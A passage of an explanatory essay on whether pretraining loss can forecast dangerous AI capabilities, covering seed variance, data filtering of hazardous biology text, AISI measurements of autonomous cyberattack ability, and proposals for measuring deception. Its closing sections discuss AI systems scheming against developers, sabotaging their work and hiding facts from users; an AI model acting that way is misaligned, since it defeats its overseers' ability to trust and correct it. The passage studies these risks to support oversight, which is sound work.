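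Du and colleagues reply that the theory behind this result applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. They also note that such studies usually fine-tune each model on the task before testing it, while their own study did not. The reply is reasonable for their models, but it is weaker for models closer to the lowest possible loss and for abilities that fine-tuning could bring out.

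More recent work suggests that the relationship between loss and task performance depends mostly on the pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others in which loss corresponded to task performance as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, even when the researchers changed the architecture, training settings or tokenizer. This supports using loss to predict task scores more strongly than the work of Du's team, which kept the architecture and tokenizer fixed.

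However, developers rarely keep the training data fixed from one generation of models to the next. If a company adds more code and technical writing, the new model may be much better at finding software flaws than a curve fitted to the previous generation would predict from its loss on the old validation text. The risk of underestimating a skill is greatest when the company is deliberately trying to improve it, as with programming.

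### Runs that differ only by chance

Forecasters usually have one training run at each size and treat its score as the score for that size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training many copies that differed only in random seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed on the longer sums. At many of the larger sizes, some models could do the longer sums and others mostly could not, with few in between. As size increased, the proportion of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result, which is what a researcher with a single run is likely to see, changed abruptly from failure to success.

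A single series of runs can therefore show a jump because the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size happened to succeed. With other seeds, the same sizes can show a steady rise. In this experiment, some runs learned the longer sums as soon as the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs learned them.

All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

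The researchers found a similar pattern in language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, an openly available model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. Copies of a model three times the size consistently scored around chance or better with only 10% MMLU.

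The copies' losses on the MMLU answers were also split, but their pretraining losses formed a single smooth peak. This is direct evidence that runs with ordinary variation in total loss can differ sharply in what they can do. But repairing a damaged model is not the same as pretraining one, and the copies differed mainly in whether they answered in the right format, which is a much simpler skill than most dangerous ones.

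If the pattern holds for large models, a company whose model failed a test for an ability could not assume that a competitor's model with the same loss would fail too. If a fifth of runs at some scale acquire the ability, and five companies each train one model at that scale, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five models will have it. A forecaster would then need to predict both the probability that a run succeeds and how good a successful run will be. Estimating that probability takes many runs.

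### More samples and fine-tuned small models

Hu and others, whose work Du and colleagues cite, proposed detecting an ability before ordinary scores show it by letting a model try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts looks the same as one that never solves it if each gets only one try. With enough attempts, a forecaster can see the success rate rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and fit a curve to it.

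The number of attempts needed rises quickly with the length of the task. If an answer has ten decisive tokens and a model is 50% accurate on each, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. With 100 decisive tokens, even a model that is 80% accurate on each succeeds only about once in five billion. Tests of long tasks would have to score the individual steps instead. The method also needs a quick way to check each attempt. Software can check whether an exploit works, but checking thousands of laboratory procedures by carrying them out is not feasible.

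The other proposal is to fine-tune small models on the task. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Snell and others in which models fine-tuned on an emergent task showed the ability at a smaller scale than they otherwise would. This suggests that some small models have the capacity for a task but see too few examples of it in ordinary text. For dangerous abilities, such a test would also show what someone with access to the model's parameters might achieve with modest extra training. However, the developer would need examples of the dangerous task and would create a model that is better at it.

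Either method still has to pass the test Christiano proposed in 2022, in which a forecaster commits to a prediction before seeing the large model's results. OpenAI came close to this with its forecast for GPT-4, but the clearest success was on problems that smaller models could already solve some of the time. *Small-Scale Experiments* still describes the results of forecasting task scores as mixed, because it involves the difficulties of predicting loss as well as others that come from later training stages and the tests themselves.

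## Evidence on dangerous capabilities themselves

Dangerous abilities are harder to study than grammar or arithmetic because models cheap enough to train many times lack them, and the companies whose models have them publish little about the training. Researchers have therefore removed hazardous subjects from the training text of small and mid-sized models to see what changes, and have tested the most capable models on cyberattacks.

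### Models that never read the hazardous text

The closest thing to a controlled test is to train two models the same way, except that one model's training data leaves out text about a particular hazard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of about 6,200 specialist biology terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage that used more scientific text. Another version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it classed as harmless.

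The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on this test, so the team kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. In a separate test of 1,076 questions, the team compared the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, without showing it the options side by side. This is close to measuring the loss on the answers. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

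| Training text | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strict filter in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the first test and nearly all of it on the second. The average score on general tests fell by half a point in one case and rose by almost two points in the other. Most of that rise came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, on which the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 47%. There is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would help with that, so differences of this size may be mostly chance, and they could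 mask a small loss of general ability.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the margin over guessing. General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. The team measured prose and code by perplexity, so two models with about the same loss on ordinary writing differed in what they knew about weapons. But the difference is only three points, and the post doesn't give the number of parameters or the share of text removed.

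Two smaller studies measured loss on the removed subject directly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They also trained a model for the same number of steps without those articles. It ended with higher loss on biology than the first model, and with lower loss on general subjects because it had spent more of its training on them.

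By the averaging identity, a higher loss on biology would have little effect on the overall loss. If the biology loss had ended half a nat higher and nothing else had improved, the average over the original mixture would have risen by 0.0185 nats, which is about the size of the Delphi team's average forecast error.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tracked the same gap as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At the largest size, an ordinary model would need about one thirtieth of the filtered model's compute to match document filtering, and less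 than one seven-thousandth to match token filtering. Scores on two sets of medical exam questions were close to chance, while scores on subjects far from medicine did not noticeably change.

The figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the ordinary loss curve below the smallest model in the series. Training compute in a series like this one grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model used only about 870 times less compute than the largest. The direction of the trend is more certain, because the gap widened with scale under both kinds of filtering. The loss on medicine therefore fell with a smaller exponent than it would have without filtering.

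Together, these experiments show that neither a general score nor the loss on general text determines a model's knowledge of a particular hazard. Someone who saw only the general scores of O'Brien's models could not have picked out the one trained on the virology papers.

This result weakens the correlation argument but doesn't refute it, since the experimenters broke the correlation on purpose. Among models trained on similar, unfiltered web text, knowledge of hazards may well rise along with everything else. But Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers now do some filtering, and developers also change their data for other reasons. A forecaster who relies on the correlation has to know what text each new model was trained on.

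Filtering does not always work, either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. Chen and colleagues added a second classifier, the one that had done best on their test documents, and the model scored slightly higher on hazard questions than it did with no filter. They suspect that the artificial test documents did not resemble real training text.

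A little text left over after filtering may also be enough for a model to learn a skill. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on documents chosen for being in English, but the model still picked up basic French from scattered quotations that made up a tiny share of the text.

### Knowing and doing

WMDP questions test what a model remembers, which is only part of what a dangerous task requires. O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a research abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so they could use facts they lacked when the prompt supplied them, as a search tool might.

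So a dangerous capability can combine rare knowledge with a broad skill such as reading comprehension or planning, and the d/p bound means that the total loss tightly constrains only the broad skill. A model whose general skills have grown steadily for years could become dangerous in some field soon after it gets the missing facts from its training text or a document in the prompt.

Tests of what people can do with a model's help come closer to measuring harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one difficult virology procedure as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked this in a laboratory. Such a ratio measures a person and a model together,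 and would be difficult to connect to the loss on any set of tokens.

The filtering experiments also compare finished models, so they don't show how quickly models acquire hazardous knowledge during training. This would be fairly easy to measure, because O'Brien and colleagues have published intermediate checkpoints for most of their models. Anyone could run the hazard questions on each checkpoint of the unfiltered model and plot the results beside its loss on general text and on biology. The plot would cover only the early part of the increase, since the finished model answers just 43% of the harder-to-guess questions correctly.

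### Cyber results and the broad trend in 2026

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a series of cyberattack measurements on leading models. The institute defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

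In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which amounts to nearly sixfold growth per year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the faster trend, a typical leading model half a year later should have had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview instead completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

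The two models also did well in larger simulations, where a model starts with a foothold in a small, undefended company network and has to complete an attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations, a 32-step attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

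Broader measures rose more steadily. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines results from several dozen benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. To compare time horizons with the index, Epoch AI converts them to logarithms, which turns an exponential trend into a straight line. On that scale, the cyber trend steepened in 2026, while the index kept rising at roughly its earlier rate.

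This looks like the situation Gwern described in 2021, in which an average stays steady while one of its parts changes suddenly. It is only an analogy to the question about loss, because Epoch's index is built from test scores of finished products, not pretraining loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the pretraining losses of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so outsiders cannot tell whether those losses fell on their expected curves. A straight-line fit over two years also doesn't rule out one or two models scoring several points above the line.

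The way the institute measures cyber ability may exaggerate the step as well. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate on a task of length T is then

s(T) = e^(−hT)

where h is the rate of fatal mistakes, and the 80% horizon is 0.22/h. Moving the horizon from 40 minutes to 12 hours requires an eighteenfold cut in h. Expressed as the chance of getting through ten minutes of work without a fatal mistake, this is a rise from 94.6% to 99.7%. A developer who tracked reliability over short stretches would have seen an improvement of five percentage points, spread over however many training steps it took.

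As with GPT-3's arithmetic, all-or-nothing scoring can turn modest progress on each step into a sudden jump in the overall success rate, though that jump is still what matters to a defender.

The size of the leap is also uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and both models almost always succeeded on the longest tasks, so AISI could not find the task length at which they begin to fail. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also compares its results with those of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. By AISI's calculation, METR's horizon doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. That small change does not establish that progress in general software work stayed on trend,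 because adding one model to a series of many seldom changes the fitted slope much.

None of these series shows where the additional cyber ability came from. It could have come from a general advance in programming, which requires many of the same skills, from training on security tasks, or from longer and more careful reasoning during the attack. Only gains from pretraining would have shown up in the pretraining loss.

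### After the pretraining curve has ended

The cyber tests include a clear example of ability changing while the pretraining loss stays fixed. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. With the limit removed, the same model, with unchanged parameters, also solved the sixth on every attempt. In its network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

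The institute's results also changed between two versions of Mythos Preview. The later version completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. AISI does not say what Anthropic had changed, but it concludes that notable jumps do not always require a new release. Testing only when a new model comes out would have missed this jump.

Reinforcement learning probably matters more than either of these. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with only 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their long chains of reasoning lead to a correct result. However, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because companies have put most of their effort into reasoning models and may also have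 given them better pretraining. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated the slower rate would have underestimated the best models by about 16 points after two years, which is most of the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

One defense of the loss curve is that post-training mostly draws out capabilities the model already gained in pretraining. Rathi and Radford take this view, citing more than a dozen earlier papers, and write that post-training "simply elicits these capabilities into a human-usable form". If so, pretraining would still limit what the finished model could do, and measurements made during pretraining would still be some evidence of it.

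The filtering experiments give the reply some support. O'Brien and colleagues suppressed hazardous knowledge in models after pretraining, then trained them further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazard. The suppression quickly wore off. Models pretrained without the hazardous documents showed no such recovery, and they also resisted 10,000 steps of training (about 300 million tokens) on text about the hazard. Later training seems to recover suppressed knowledge far more easily than it teaches knowledge the model never had.

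This view fits factual knowledge well, but carrying out an attack depends more on choosing well at each step and recovering from mistakes than on knowing facts. A model can practise both skills in reinforcement learning without reading anything new. Practice can also turn a very unreliable ability into a dependable one. Even if this is called "elicitation", it is just as big a change for the people defending a network.

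Even if the reply is entirely right, a smooth loss curve still does not imply that abilities grow gradually. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model sometimes gets right. Suppose a model solves a type of task once in a million attempts, and its developer allows 10,000 attempts during training. The model then has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, so there is almost never a success to reward. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in a thousand, the developer can expect about ten successes for training to reinforce.

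For a 1,000-token answer, that thousandfold improvement corresponds to a fall in loss of 6.9 nats in total, or 0.007 nats per token. The Delphi team's forecasts of total loss were off by more than twice that on average. An improvement too small to notice in pretraining could therefore determine whether the next stage of training works at all, and if it works, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

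Developers can soften this effect by starting with easier tasks or rewarding partial progress, and it is also softer when a task has many acceptable answers, as real tasks usually do. A company could measure how sharp the effect is in practice by taking several saved copies from a single pretraining run, giving each the same reinforcement learning, and plotting their final scores against their starting loss. If the scores rose steadily as the starting loss fell, gradualists would have much better evidence than the pretraining curve alone provides.

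### Losses that could stand in for hacking or deception

The task-specific argument requires measuring loss on the dangerous ability itself, or on something close to it. The filtering studies have tried this for scientific knowledge, and their results suggest that it can work. Rathi and Radford got no useful signal from medical exam questions in their smaller models, which were too weak even without filtering. But the loss on medical articles varied predictably with scale, starting from the smallest model. A developer tracking that loss could have extrapolated it long before exam scores rose above chance.

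Average loss on a single subject can mislead in the same way as average loss on all text. A model could have a high average loss on biology because it predicts a few tokens very badly and the rest as well as ever. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the losses on individual tokens. They found that their proposed method, which confines biology to a removable part of the network, had raised losses broadly across the subject. The same plot would be useful to someone monitoring for dangerous capabilities, because a fall in loss on a few decisive tokens could matter more than a larger fall in the average.

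A falling loss on specialist text may also reflect the text's style more than its content. *DETER* (2026) reports results for models of up to about one billion parameters whose training data had been filtered to remove medical text. The largest needed only 100,000 further tokens of medical articles, about the length of a novel, to match the loss of an unfiltered model. It seems unlikely to have learned medicine from so little text. It may have learned mostly how such articles are written, or the filter may have left it with a good deal of medical knowledge. In the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, which measured answers to questions, further training on 300 million tokens did not undo the filtering. The models and filters differ, but the contrast is a reason to measure loss on answers that require knowledge rather than on whole documents.

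Someone still has to choose which documents or tokens to watch. One method Chen and colleagues tried for their filter chooses documents using only losses. It compares an ordinary model with one trained on harmful documents, and flags text that the second model predicts much better. On their artificial test documents, this method was less accurate than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A similar comparison, made token by token, could find the places where specialist knowledge helps prediction.

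In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) confine hazardous knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch off. The difference in loss with a module on and off would directly measure what that knowledge contributes. Anthropic, which has published a summary of the work, cautions that the evaluations measure next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks, and that some dangerous abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

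That difficulty is serious for autonomous hacking. A developer could record successful attacks on a simulated network and measure a model's loss on the decisive commands, given everything before them. But each recording covers only one of many possible routes, and any mistakes in it were made by the recorded attacker rather than by the model being tested.

AISI avoids both problems by counting how many of the 32 steps in its simulation a model completes on average. The count is a task score rather than a loss, but it gives partial credit, so it can rise before any model completes all the steps. However, a model must be able to operate a computer to complete even the first few steps, so a small model partway through pretraining would score zero.

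Deception is harder still, because it concerns what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which do not depend on particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. If we cannot identify the documents that teach a behaviour, it is not obvious which tokens we should measure the loss on.

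Novels, trial transcripts and histories of espionage are full of people who lie, so a model needs to understand lying to predict them well. A low loss on such text is a sign that the model understands lying, but not that it would deceive its users. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could scheme against its developers or sabotage their work. The loss on those papers would be a narrower measure of how much a model knows about such strategies, though not of whether it would use them.

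Researchers could measure the behaviour more directly by writing situations that give the model some reason to hide a fact it can demonstrably state, then comparing the probabilities it assigns to an honest and a dishonest reply. They could repeat this on every saved copy, before and after post-training. The results would depend heavily on the situations and the wording of the replies, but they could show a particular lie becoming more likely while it was still too rare for a short test to catch.
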